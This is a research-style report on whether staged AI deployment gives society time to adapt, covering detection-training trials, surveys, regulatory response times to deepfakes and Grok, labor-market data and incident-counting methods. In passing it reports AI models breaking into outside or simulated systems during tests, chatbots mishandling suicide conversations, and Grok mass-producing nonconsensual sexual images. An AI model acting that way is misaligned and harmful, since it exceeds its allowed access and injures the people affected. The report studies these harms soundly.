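In the 2021 trial, pooling employees' reports of suspicious emails worked well as a way to detect attacks on the rest of the company. This can succeed where training fails. If each recipient has only a 5% chance of reporting a phishing email, the chance that none of the first 100 recipients reports it is 0.6%. An organization can therefore adapt even if most of its members learn nothing, as long as a few report the attack and someone acts quickly on their reports. AI could weaken this defense by writing a different email for each employee, which would make one person's report less useful to the others.

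### Faces from five generators

The hospital's trial could not show what happens when the deception itself improves, but *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing this. In the study, 524 people tried to tell photographs of real faces from AI-made ones, before and after a short training course. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five image generators, from StyleGAN2, published in 2020, to the one that OpenAI offered with GPT-5 in 2025. They also randomly assigned each person to either a general course covering all five generators or a shorter one on the typical defects of the assigned generator. The table gives average accuracy when participants judged one picture at a time, where guessing would score 50%.

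| Generator | General course: before | After | Specific course: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

The general course barely helped people judge GPT-5's pictures and made them worse at judging Stable Diffusion's. The specific course helped with both, probably because the generators make different mistakes. Pictures from the older generators regularly had mismatched earrings, malformed teeth and meaningless backgrounds. Guo and colleagues found none of these in their 100 sample pictures from GPT-5, where the most common clue was that everything looked a little too perfect. Someone who had learned to spot fakes from the older pictures would have been looking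 for the wrong clues.

When 342 of the original participants came back five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Ordinary security courses have done worse. In several studies that Ho and colleagues review, gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months. But the returning participants saw pictures from the same generator as before, so the follow-up tested their memory and not whether the skill carries over to a better generator. If image generators change nearly as often as OpenAI's language models, people may remember a lesson after it has stopped being useful.

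The trial had no untrained group, so practice may account for part of the gains, although it does not easily explain why one course worked so much better than the other on the newest pictures. The researchers also used the generators' output without selecting among the pictures, whereas a fraudster can make fifty and use the most convincing one.

Before any training, participants were right 75% to 82% of the time about the newest pictures, which came from GPT-5, but only 57% or 58% of the time about StyleGAN2's. This could mean that the public has learned from years of seeing glossy AI pictures, which would support staged deployment, or GPT-5's pictures may just be glossier. People aged 18 to 24 did better than older participants, possibly because they had seen more AI pictures, but their advantage was also large on GRAM-HD, an academic model that few of them can have come across.

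A single accuracy score can also hide a change in how suspicious people are. A person might at first correctly flag 60% of fakes and wrongly flag 20% of real photographs, then, after a year of stories about deepfakes, flag 80% of fakes and 40% of real photographs. If the test has equal numbers of each, accuracy is 70% both times, even though the person now catches more fakes and mistakes twice as many real photographs for fakes.

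In another training trial, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), US government analysts took a 30-minute lesson built around 50 AI-made images and 7 real ones. They improved mainly because their accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 percentage points, though the interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7 points, so the true gain could be very small. The result suggests that good training can undo excessive suspicion, which exposure alone might increase. One of OpenAI's hopes in staging GPT-2's release was that the public would learn to trust text a little less, which is an improvement only if people still believe most of what is true.

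### Separating human learning from better models

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection a "moving target", because generators improve while people gain experience of them. A test on one date measures the two together. To separate them, researchers should keep the pictures from an old model and give them to a new group of comparable people each year, alongside pictures from the latest model. If *A* is average accuracy, the change from one year to the next splits into two parts:

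*A*(new model, later) − *A*(old model, earlier) = [*A*(old model, later) − *A*(old model, earlier)] + [*A*(new model, later) − *A*(old model, later)]

The first bracket is what people have learned, and the second is the effect of the change in the model. Suppose that people score 75% on the current model's pictures in 2026. In 2027 a fresh group scores 82% on those same pictures but 70% on the new model's. Learning has raised scores by 7 points, and the change of model has lowered them by 12. Researchers who tested only the latest model each year would see a fall of 5 points and might conclude that nobody had learned anything. Staged deployment would be failing on this task if the second effect outweighed the first in release after release.

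The groups have to be new each time, because people who take a test twice get better at the test. The researchers also need to recruit them in the same way, or better scores from a younger sample in the second year could be mistaken for learning. The task should interrupt people in the middle of something else, as a real fraud does. Ho and colleagues suspect that earlier laboratory studies found large benefits from phishing training partly because volunteers had set aside time for it. Volunteers in one such study spent 15 minutes on the lessons.

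Even a clear rise in scores on the old pictures would not show that public release caused it, since people also learn from schools and news reports. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning half of their participants to use the current model for several weeks, keeping the other half away from it, and testing everyone on the next model when it comes out. This would test the central claim of staged deployment almost directly. If the users did no better than the others over several generations of models, it would be hard to see what the public was learning from the releases. If they did clearly better, that would be some of the best evidence so far for staged deployment. Recruiting should begin before the release, because people who haven't used a model become harder to find each week after it comes out.

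### Worry and readiness

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and much more common. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 US adults, interviewed between 24 and 28 September 2026. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

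Almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. That is awkward for a company whose method is meant to give people time to adjust. But the poll measures how worried people are, which may not reflect how prepared they are. The 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, for example, presumably doesn't mean that Democrats are that much worse at recognizing a cloned voice. The question was also about the pace of AI development, and a company could release its models more slowly without changing that pace.

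Awareness is a slightly better measure of adaptation, but knowing that AI can fake a face does not enable people to spot the fake. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* cites a 2021 finding that neither awareness nor a financial reward made people better at detecting deepfakes. Stated readiness, or what people and organizations say they could do, is a better measure than awareness. Only tested readiness, or how they perform when someone tests them, measures adaptation directly.

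UC San Diego Health is a rare case in which one organization's readiness on paper can be compared with its tested readiness. Most of its staff clicked on at least one simulated phishing attack within eight campaigns, although the hospital would have looked very well prepared in a survey. It had a compulsory yearly security course and monthly phishing simulations, a combination the US health department recommends, and on average 83.7% of staff were up to date with the course. Those who had finished the course in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

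A preparedness survey of firms, hospitals or schools would be much more informative if it included a drill. A firm's payment clerks could get a call in a cloned version of their director's voice. A hospital could run a ward for a day without computers, and a school could mix AI-written essays in with those teachers are marking. If managers first predicted how many of their people would fail, comparing their predictions with the results would show how far to trust the answers of organizations that only filled in the questionnaire. Repeating the drill with each new generation of models would measure how well organizations are adapting.

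### What experts think of staging

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures, including "deploying powerful models in stages". A majority agreed that this measure would effectively reduce each of the four risks in the survey: 62% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, 59% for disruption of critical sectors, 58% for bias and discrimination, and 51% for damage to democracy. Support for reporting incidents and sharing security information ranged from 70% to 91%.

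Each expert also chose, from the 27 measures, the ten they thought would work best together. Staged deployment was on 41% of the lists, and independent audits before release were on 64%. Random choice would put any given measure on 37% of the lists, so the experts seem to have regarded staging as reasonable practice but hardly as the center of a safety strategy. A developer can do both by having each stage audited before it begins.

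The experts gave even this moderate support after Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. In practice, AI companies have mostly staged their releases by choice and on their own terms. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and just 8% of participants worked in industry, which may have made the group more cautious than the field as a whole. The survey also left out specialists in education and labor markets, where people may need a long time to adjust.

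Some experts objected that certain risks appear only at scale. A limited release can reveal harms that affect users individually, but not harms that depend on how many people use the model. For example, a trial in which 1% of job applicants wrote their applications with AI would show that those applicants benefit, with little effect on anyone else. It would not show that employers can no longer learn much from applications once every applicant uses AI.

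Experts also pointed out that bad actors can wait for the full release. An attacker who wants the strongest version has no reason to attract attention by misusing a weaker one. If most serious attackers would wait, the developer learns almost nothing from a first stage with little misuse. This is a strong objection to treating early stages as a test for deliberate misuse, but a weaker one to staging releases to gain time, because defenders can work while the attackers wait. Experts also worried that staging does not restrain open models and that a smooth first stage might give false assurance.

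A later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked experts how likely 24 risks were to turn catastrophic between 2025 and 2030. They put 18 of the risks above 10% under business as usual, and five, including cyberattacks and unemployment, stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss could count as a catastrophe, so the threshold was uneven. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers, governments and other bodies that set the rules. The hospital trial gives some support to assigning responsibility this way, because if training individuals prevents only about two clicks per hundred emails, most of the protection has to come from institutions.

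## How long governments, schools and employers take to respond

If most of the protection has to come from institutions, staged deployment depends on how quickly they act. Researchers can measure this speed because laws, rulings and company announcements are dated, but people usually argue from examples, such as a regulator that took years or another that took days.

### Five dates for each harm

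For each harm, a researcher can look up the first credible demonstration that AI can cause it, the first documented case, the first official response, the day a rule took force, and the first good evidence that the rule works. Let *K* be the earlier of the first two dates, when people first knew of the danger, and call the other three *O*, *F* and *E*. The adaptation lag is then

*L* = (*O* − *K*) + (*F* − *O*) + (*E* − *F*)

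Splitting the lag into three parts shows where the delay occurred. A legislature that ignores a harm for five years and then passes a law in one year has a different problem from one that starts at once and takes six years. The last date is the hardest to find. A rule may work for some time before anyone shows that it does, so measuring to *E* can overstate the lag. Stopping at *F* understates it if the rule does little.

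The choice of starting date can greatly change the measured response time. In March 2019 criminals apparently used a cloned voice to trick a British energy company into sending them €220,000. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire got calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, and the US Federal Communications Commission then ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-made voices. The ruling took 18 days if counted from the New Hampshire calls, or almost five years if counted from the 2019 fraud. Researchers should choose the starting date before they look up the response, and give both results where two dates are defensible.

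### Why unanswered harms must stay in the sample

Suppose a researcher studies six harms. Governments responded to three of them after 6, 12 and 24 months. They have not yet responded to the other three, which people have known about for 9, 36 and 48 months. If the researcher leaves out those three because they have no end date, the median response time is 12 months.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they deal with it by counting each patient for as long as they could observe them. This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the share of harms still without a response after time *t* as

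*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every response time up to *t*

Here *d* is the number of responses at that moment, and *n* is the number of harms still under observation and without a response just before it. At 6 months, *n* is six. At 12 months it is four, because one harm has had a response and people have known about another for only nine months. At 24 months it is three. The share without a response after two years is 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 42%, and the median response time is 24 months, twice the first answer.

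Dropping the open cases can also make institutions seem to be speeding up when they aren't. By December 2026, any completed response to a harm that first appeared in January 2025 must have taken less than two years, while a response to a harm from 2018 could have taken eight. The average for recent harms will therefore be shorter even if governments work at the same speed as before. A researcher who starts from a list of laws makes the same mistake, because the list omits harms that no law addresses. If a government investigates a harm and publishes its reasons for not acting, that should count as a separate outcome rather than an endless delay.

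### A small comparison

The cases below are few, and most are well known because somebody eventually acted, so typical lags are probably longer.

| Case | People knew of it by | First rule, ruling or guidance | Time taken | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, US federal law | 2017 | Criminal ban, May 2025; removal duty, May 2026 | More than 7 years; more than 8 | Public use |
| Cloned voices in US robocalls | March 2019 | Ruling, February 2024 | 4 years 11 months | Public use |
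| Orders for dangerous DNA, US | June 2006 | Voluntary guidance, October 2010 | 4 years 4 months | Warnings |
| General-purpose AI models, EU | November 2022 | Duties for developers, August 2025; enforcement powers, August 2026 | 2 years 8 months; 3 years 8 months | Warnings, then public use |
| ChatGPT in New York City schools | November 2022 | Ban on school networks, January 2023 | 5 weeks | Public use |
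| Grok's sexual images, Indonesia | Late December 2025 | National block, January 2026 | About 2 weeks | Public use |
| Grok's sexual images, UK regulator | Late December 2025 | Investigation still open in mid-October 2026 | More than 9 months so far | Public use |

The two quickest responses were bans on access. They don't count as adaptation under Bernardi and colleagues' definition, because they restricted use of a tool without making people better at coping with it. New York's pupils could still use ChatGPT at home, and the city dropped its ban after about four months.

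### Grok, from small harm to large

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In May 2025 people noticed that users could give it a photograph of a woman and have it replace her clothes with a bikini or lingerie. By late December this had become a craze. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics sampled images from the last week of the year and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of them apparently women. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that on 5 and 6 January 2026 Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour.

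Governments then responded quickly. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), the British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to reply, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within a week of one another. X limited image replies to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that users could no longer have Grok undress real people.

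Measured from late December, this response was about as fast as institutions ever act. But staged deployment is supposed to catch harm while it is small, and this harm was small and visible in May. Any changes xAI made in the next seven months did not stop the same kind of request from working in December. The second of the five conditions held, since the harm showed early, but the third did not hold until the harm was very large.

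The quick responses also had limited effect. The three countries lifted their blocks after 22, 12 and 5 days. Some users could still make the images after X's announcement, and people were still using Grok for sexual deepfakes in June. A study that took 14 January as the end of the lag would record a successful response in about two weeks, even though there was still no effective defense five months later.

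Ofcom opened its investigation within a week but had not finished it nine months later. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that on 15 January the regulator called X's changes a "welcome development" and carried on investigating. By law, Ofcom has to gather evidence, send the company a provisional decision and consider its reply before making a final one. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request*, a reply to a member of the public, confirmed that it had opened the investigation but had issued no notice of a violation to X or xAI. In mid-October Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case. The legal steps slow the investigation, but they protect companies from arbitrary punishment, and a court might overturn a decision made without them.

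General rules may come before that decision. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### A removal law, one year later

Deepfake pornography began in 2017 with face-swapping software that no company was releasing in stages. The US federal response, the Take It Down Act, became law on 19 May 2025. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the law bans knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or synthetic. Prosecutors could use the ban immediately, but platforms had a year to build a system for removing images, according to CyberScoop. That requirement was still more than four months from taking effect when users flooded X with pictures generated by Grok.

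On 19 May 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the duty of platforms to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) had written to 15 large platforms beforehand, and it opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to comply. It told businesses that platforms could be fined $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). On 20 May, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

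Removing an image helps the person in it, if she finds it, but does little to stop the tool from making more. At the rate Oh measured, Grok could have made more than 320,000 further images in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one.

A rule is now in force, so the remaining date to look for is the first evidence that it works. Complaint numbers will be a poor guide to this. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims in September how to use the website, so a later rise in complaints could mean that platforms were doing worse or that more people had heard of it. More useful measures would be the monthly share of valid requests that platforms met within 48 hours and how often removed images came back. Platforms have to log requests to meet the deadline, so most should be able to provide these figures.

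### Old powers, new laws and the pace of releases

Responses seem to come faster when somebody already has the power to act. The Federal Communications Commission interpreted a law from 1991, New York's schools controlled their own networks, and Indonesia could already block websites. On the day Ofcom opened its case, the British government promised that a ban on creating intimate deepfakes, which Parliament had passed in 2025, would come into force that week. Visible harm led the government to bring the ban into force sooner, which is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that people react to what they can see. But public use had been causing visible harm since 2017, and the United States had no federal ban until 2025.

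Other responses began with warnings. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA by post, and four years later the US government published voluntary guidance on screening such orders. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, but negotiators wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict them and fine their developers.

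The newest American rules for frontier models are voluntary. AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, after several models broke into outside systems during tests that summer. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the break-ins prompted the accord, testing revealed the problem without a public release. A study of response times should treat the case as unresolved until those deadlines pass, then record whether each was met.

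OpenAI releases models far faster than most of these institutions respond. It released six main models between 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, about one every seven weeks, all within the year that platforms had to prepare for the Take It Down Act. It released five during Ofcom's first nine months on the Grok case, including the last three of those six.

That comparison matters only where a new model changes the problem the response must address. The Take It Down Act covers both real and synthetic images, so a better image generator does not make it obsolete, and the EU's powers extend to future models. A slow general law can therefore be more useful than a quick repair to one product. But a law gives no protection before it takes effect, and the best open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. All of the new laws in the table took much longer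 than that. A government that expects to need a power against a dangerous model should therefore create that power before the model exists.

### Employment, where nobody agrees when the clock started

Job losses are harder to date than deepfakes, because a person who never got an interview does not know whether AI was the reason. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US, estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, but would have 33.4 million if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). According to the report, the shortfall is mostly because employers stopped hiring, rather than because they laid people off.

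About 700,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs are an actual fall in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the old trend had continued, so the estimate depends on that trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the trend after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the whole gap would disappear.

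The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The fall also began only months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced much office work with it. Workers staying in their jobs may be another cause, since this leaves fewer openings for newcomers, with or without AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'People just do not want the world to change so much'*, quotes the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, as saying that this "job hugging" is real but mostly confined to one part of the economy.

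Comparing industries gives better evidence. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. This difference is consistent with AI taking over beginners' tasks. But technology companies, which use AI heavily, also hired heavily in the pandemic and are sensitive to interest rates, so the comparison does not fully separate AI's effect from these other causes.

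Evidence from other studies is mixed. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports data suggesting that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), economists were less sure that AI is to blame. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most, and the effect was concentrated among the lowest earners. They detected no effect on employment. Edlich and Slok work for an investment firm, and their data end before 2026. Totals for a whole occupation could also hide a hiring freeze for beginners. Still, their result does not fit easily with the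 claim that AI has mainly removed white-collar jobs.

Employers' explanations are little help in judging whether AI is causing job losses. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Altman has said some companies practice "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Employers can also stop recruiting without explaining why.

With so little agreement about the cause, the length of the lag depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from April 2023, it took more than three years for RAISE US to launch, in June 2026, with over $500 million for training and job programs, first in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The funding comes to about $330 for each missing job, if the estimate is right, but RAISE US helped produce that estimate and exists to address the problem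 it measures. If the lag is instead counted from proof that AI is the cause, it has not begun, because nobody has proved this yet. By that measure, a government that responded a month after the proof could appear prompt even if the harm had begun years earlier. For slow harms like this one, researchers should count from the first credible warning as well as from the first proof.

### Two readings of Altman's "inertia"

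Sam Altman expected AI to disrupt the economy soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and he now believes the industry was too ambitious about timelines, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. In an interview that the podcaster David Senra released on 23 August 2026, Altman said that "the economy just has so much inertia" and that people keep buying from the same companies. He had told a conference in May that he was "delighted to be wrong" about the pace of job losses, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* (2026).

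Sam Altman welcomes the delay, which he expects to make the transition "smoother and slower". The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reports that he also called inertia "probably a good feature of human society" in the same interview. His remark can be read as supporting staged deployment, because slow diffusion gives schools, employers and governments time to prepare.

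The same words can also mean that society is not adapting, because people who keep doing what they have always done are not learning new work or writing new rules. Altman's example was the video rental chain Blockbuster, whose customers kept coming after Netflix began mailing DVDs. Their loyalty kept the company going for several years, but it went bankrupt in 2010.

Slow adoption of AI can give institutions time to prepare, and they can still waste that time. To measure how far each is true, researchers would need to track what share of employers use AI for work that beginners used to do and, separately, what share of workers have a realistic route into another job. If the first figure rises from 10% to 30% over two years while the second rises from 2% to 4%, adoption has been slow and the time has still been wasted. Counting AI users alone cannot show whether the time is being wasted, because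 use can be low whether or not people are preparing. Slow adoption by institutions also does not slow down misuse, as when Grok users made thousands of images an hour.

The delay may also end abruptly. Altman blamed the lack of an "iPhone moment" for AI mostly on a "product failure", because he thinks all the technical pieces already exist. If he is right, one well-designed product could bring much of the capability overhang into use at once, and OpenAI is among the companies trying to design it.

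## What incident counts can and cannot show

A study of how fast institutions respond has to begin with a list of harms, and for AI most such lists come from the news. A journalist reports that a chatbot encouraged a suicide or that fraudsters cloned a daughter's voice, and a database editor turns the story into a record. The number of records depends partly on how much people use AI and how hard anyone looks for trouble, so neither a rising total nor a flat one reliably shows whether society is keeping up with the harm.

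### Who counts, and what gets in

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors accept or reject it under rules that grow as hard cases come up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total stayed under 100 before 2022. The total for 2024 depends on when one looks it up, because editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

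The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that searches much more widely. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where harm could plausibly occur), and everything else. The monthly total reached 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025.

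Hazards explain part of that difference. On 1 December the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a plan to launch a data center into orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning about falling asset prices, neither of which had hurt anyone. In another entry, it combined real attacks on Canadian government services with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain, and classed the whole entry as an incident. The software can also count one event twice, because it stops adding articles to an event after four days and is likely to treat later coverage as a new event. The human editors make fewer such mistakes, but they work slowly and rely heavily on English-language media.

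According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes about 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity. Because the tracker reuses the database's records, a rise in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

Developers also publish cases from their own monitoring. They can see things that no journalist could, but they choose what to release. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, points out that a company that invests more in detection will report more incidents.

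All of these sources miss harm that builds slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyzed 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event anyone could report.

### How reports can triple while AI gets safer

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. If *E* is the amount of use, *h* the number of harmful incidents per use, and *r* the share of incidents that someone reports, then

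reports = *E* × *h* × *r*

Suppose actual incidents rise from 100 to 150 in a year, while the share reported rises from 10% to 20% because journalists have become more interested in AI. Reported incidents triple, from 10 to 30, although actual incidents have grown by only half. If people also used AI twice as much as the year before, incidents per use have fallen by a quarter.

Incident counts can also hide a real increase. If incidents double from 100 to 200 while the share reported falls from 10% to 5%, there are 10 reports in both years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that this kind of error is now the larger one in the AI Incident Database, because AI failures make less news as AI becomes routine. So it is unclear whether the published trend is too steep or too shallow.

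Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three quantities for one harm. They asked how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases among those OECD entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
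| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Most of the OECD entries were duplicates or general articles about the problem. The number of raw entries rose nearly tenfold, but on these estimates the harm rose by two thirds in total and fell by almost half per conversation.

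The estimates are rough. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how well successive models handled difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of good responses to be about 40% until July 2025, 80% after GPT-5 came out in August, and 92% after an update in October. They then applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. The true share of conversations handled badly was probably lower in both years, because OpenAI had picked the test conversations for their difficulty. After allowing for their uncertainty, the researchers estimated a 59% chance that harm per use fell as use grew and a 10% chance that it rose. In the remaining cases the trend was too weak to classify.

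If the improvement is real, it is evidence for staged deployment, since later models handled a known problem better. But the number of conversations that went badly grew by an estimated 1.6 million. More people can be harmed even after a developer makes each use much safer, if the number of users grows faster than the risk falls.

### A check against crash reports

California provides a rare chance to test a news-based count against a complete one. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and the number of miles their cars drove each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these collisions with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

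The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state's count reached 22. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they moved together perfectly. Allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two assignments matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

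So the database was almost useless as a guide to whether crashes were becoming more common, though its editors never set out to collect minor collisions, and some of their cases happened outside California. Harms from chatbots and deepfakes have no mandatory record to check against, and there is little reason to think news coverage tracks them any better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

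Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents hardly changed, while incidents per million miles drifted downward. That decline is not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that the cars became safer, but nobody could have tested for it without the mileage figures.

### Making the counts comparable

Dividing incident counts by use works only when the measure of use suits the harm. We can count miles driven for cars or conversations for chatbots, but criminals don't disclose how often they use AI, and most of their failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that they could not classify the trend in either.

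The OECD instead divides the number of incidents by the number of AI-related events in the media. In January the OECD (2026) found that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of those events, and its website now describes that share as falling. This method corrects for growing interest in AI, but media coverage is a poor stand-in for use. For example, a crash in AI stock prices produces more stories about AI and so lowers the share about harm, even if AI is causing as much harm as before.

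Counting severe harms separately removes some of the reporting bias. Journalists are more likely to cover a death than an insulting chatbot, so they should catch a larger and steadier share of the worst cases. However, people have to agree on what is severe. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research graded the same 10 incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Severe cases are also few, so yearly counts can change by chance. Suppose a database has 4 deaths one year and 8 the next, with equal use. Even if the danger hasn't changed, there is a 19% chance that at least 8 of the 12 deaths would fall in the second year.

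Incident counts depend as much on how hard people search as on what journalists write. *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 records between May and July, up 36% from 109 in the previous three months. But the editor, Daniel Atherton, had searched for overlooked cases in Kosovo after reading about fake videos in an election there, and at least 15 of the new records came from Kosovo. Without those 15, the rise is 22%. Other new records concerned old events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

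These exploratory searches are worth doing because they find harms that nobody else has noticed, but the cases they find shouldn't be counted in a trend. To measure a trend, editors would need to run the same search of the same sources every month, date each case by when it happened, and wait equally long before closing each month's count. The wait matters because the self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, so recent months always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. The OECD's software searches more evenly, but the OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been going back over older entries since. Until it finishes, a comparison of 2023 with 2025 will partly reflect the change in method.

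Even a perfectly steady count would mix new kinds of failure, which staged deployment expects, with repeats of known ones, which should become rarer. The AI Incident Database's "variant" category could help separate the two. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the database defines a variant as an event whose causes, harms and type of system resemble those of an earlier incident. Legal citations invented by AI are an obvious candidate. An American court fined lawyers for filing them in 2023, and the database was still adding such cases in the summer of 2026. Some of the blame belongs to lawyers who do not check their work, so a repeat may show that users, rather than the developer, have failed to adapt, but either failure would count against staged deployment.

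### The attack figures of autumn 2026

National agencies do not depend on journalists, so their figures avoid some of these problems. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

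The "marked rise" is not expressed as a rate, and investigators will find more signs of AI once they start looking for them. The agency's description of the attacks is more useful than the trend. If ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, the defenses existed but too few organizations had put them in place. That points more to slow adaptation than to an ability that surprised defenders. Some attackers also used resold access to models whose developers could in principle have cut them off.

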